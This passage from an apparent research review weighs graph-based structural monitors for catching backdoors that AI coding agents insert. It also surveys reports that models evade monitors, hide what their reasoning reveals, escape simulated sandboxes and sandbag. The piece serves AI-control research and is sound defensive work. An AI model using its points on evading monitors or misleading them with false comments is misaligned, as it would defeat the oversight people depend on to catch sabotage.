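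The monitor also has to compare small enough pieces of code. In a large program, one added branch barely changes the overall similarity score. Comparing one function at a time makes the addition easier to detect, but each extra comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. If the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless functions and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag about 2% of harmless changes that touch 20 functions. Very short functions also contain too little code to compare reliably. Contest solutions are usually short, so the forum post's result is little help in choosing how much code to compare at a time in a large project.

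Honest programmers and honest models solve the same problem in different ways, and a monitor must accept nearly all of their solutions. The published evidence is discouraging. On EXHIB's contest programs, the best model ranked a matching pair above a non-matching one only 86% of the time. Training on many honest solutions could help, but the network might also learn to ignore small malicious additions. The forum post's network apparently avoided this problem on one dataset, unless it was partly detecting who had written the code.

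Speed is less of an obstacle. Marchezan and colleagues' embedding detector would take less than three minutes to compare 10,000 short changes with one reference each. Graph matching is slower, and two graphs of 5,500 nodes would need about 30 million node comparisons per round. But a monitor compares each change with only one or a few references, while a search for a vulnerable function may have to check millions of candidates. Writing the reference would probably take longer than the comparison.

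Finally, reviewers need to know why the monitor raised an alarm. If it gave only a score, they would have to reread the whole change, 207 times in the example. A list of unmatched parts gets long after an honest rewrite. LILY's reports stayed short, but LILY had to run the program to produce them. The forum post gives no figures for how often its network's attention weights point to the right lines. Even a correct location may not be enough. Claude Opus 4.6 found the dnsmasq backdoor but mistook it for a legitimate feature.

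Erbacher argues in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that researchers should analyse false positives as thoroughly as true positives. For a structural monitor, they could record which honest programs it flagged and which parts caused the alarm. If most false alarms came from one kind of harmless rewrite, developers might be able to prevent them. The forum post gives no such breakdown.

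### Arguments for structural monitors

One argument for structural comparison is that the forum post's network may need little compute to run. Its classifier head, the final part, has about a hundred-thousandth as many parameters as the rival Qwen model. However, the post does not give the size of the other parts, the running time, or the compute needed for a second model to write the references. Nobody seems to have measured the total compute such a monitor needs.

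Another argument for a structural monitor is that it may make different mistakes from a language model. The post's author reasons that if the agent and its monitor are both frontier language models with similar designs, they will share blind spots. The network caught 70% of backdoors and Qwen caught 8%, so if both judged the same backdoors, the network caught and Qwen missed at least 62% of them. This difference exists mostly because Qwen caught so few. The post does not report whether Qwen caught any that the network missed.

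Results from a stronger monitor would be more informative. Claude Sonnet 5 caught most of the older models' backdoors in Debsarkar and Nahata's test, but no published study compares its mistakes with a graph network's on the same programs. The test also gave little evidence that Sonnet 5 is worse at catching backdoors it wrote itself.

An agent might also mislead a language model with a false explanation in a program's comments, but a network that receives only a graph never gets the comments. This advantage follows from the design, but no one has measured its size. People can get the same advantage with a language model by removing the comments before it reads the code, as Engels and colleagues did. However, some graph networks do use words from the program, such as the names of variables and functions, and the forum post does not say whether its graphs included these.

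### Arguments against them

The evidence for the false-alarm problem is broad but mostly indirect. In tests on student assignments and contest programs, honest solutions to the same problem often had little structure in common. Those tests did not measure a monitor's false-positive rate on code from agents. The forum post reported that rate, but only for a single dataset, which may have made honest code easy to recognise.

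Nobody has measured how often real software projects have a usable reference, so the problem of missing references is harder to judge. It is probably smaller for routine maintenance than for new software.

There is even less evidence about opponents who know how the monitor works. The forum post includes no tests against them. In malware research, one kind of disguise made a detector miss nearly every match, so a method that is accurate on ordinary programs can be very inaccurate on disguised ones. That result does not directly apply to monitors of coding agents, because the disguised functions contained no sabotage.

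Control researchers care most about informed opponents. Redwood Research wants evaluators to measure what a model can do against the safeguards when it tries. The 70% recall comes from backdoors whose writers were not trying to evade this particular network, so it can't be used to estimate how much sabotage the network would stop in a control scheme.

### Monitoring practice in late 2026

There is now more reason to try new kinds of monitor, because existing ones may be losing some of their advantages. Taylor and colleagues report that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some of them faster than AISI expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes several of these changes. Frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and they have become better at controlling what their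 written reasoning reveals when asked to do so. In tests where AISI told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions.

A structural monitor needs only the finished code, so it would keep working if an agent stopped writing out its reasoning. But it would lack the evidence of intent that reasoning can provide. If an agent wrote that it was adding a branch to steal money, a monitor that reads the reasoning could report the plan, while a graph of the code would show only the branch. AISI concludes that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

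Developers use more than one monitor. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers automated monitoring after the fact, pull request reviews, and classifiers that can block an agent's actions within the company. It assesses "diffuse sandbagging" separately from other reversible threats and argues that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from either.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's outside assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment low, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They also found the report's evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and were not confident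 that its methods would detect a higher level of risk.

Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report. They describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and METR says it changed none of its own conclusions before publication.
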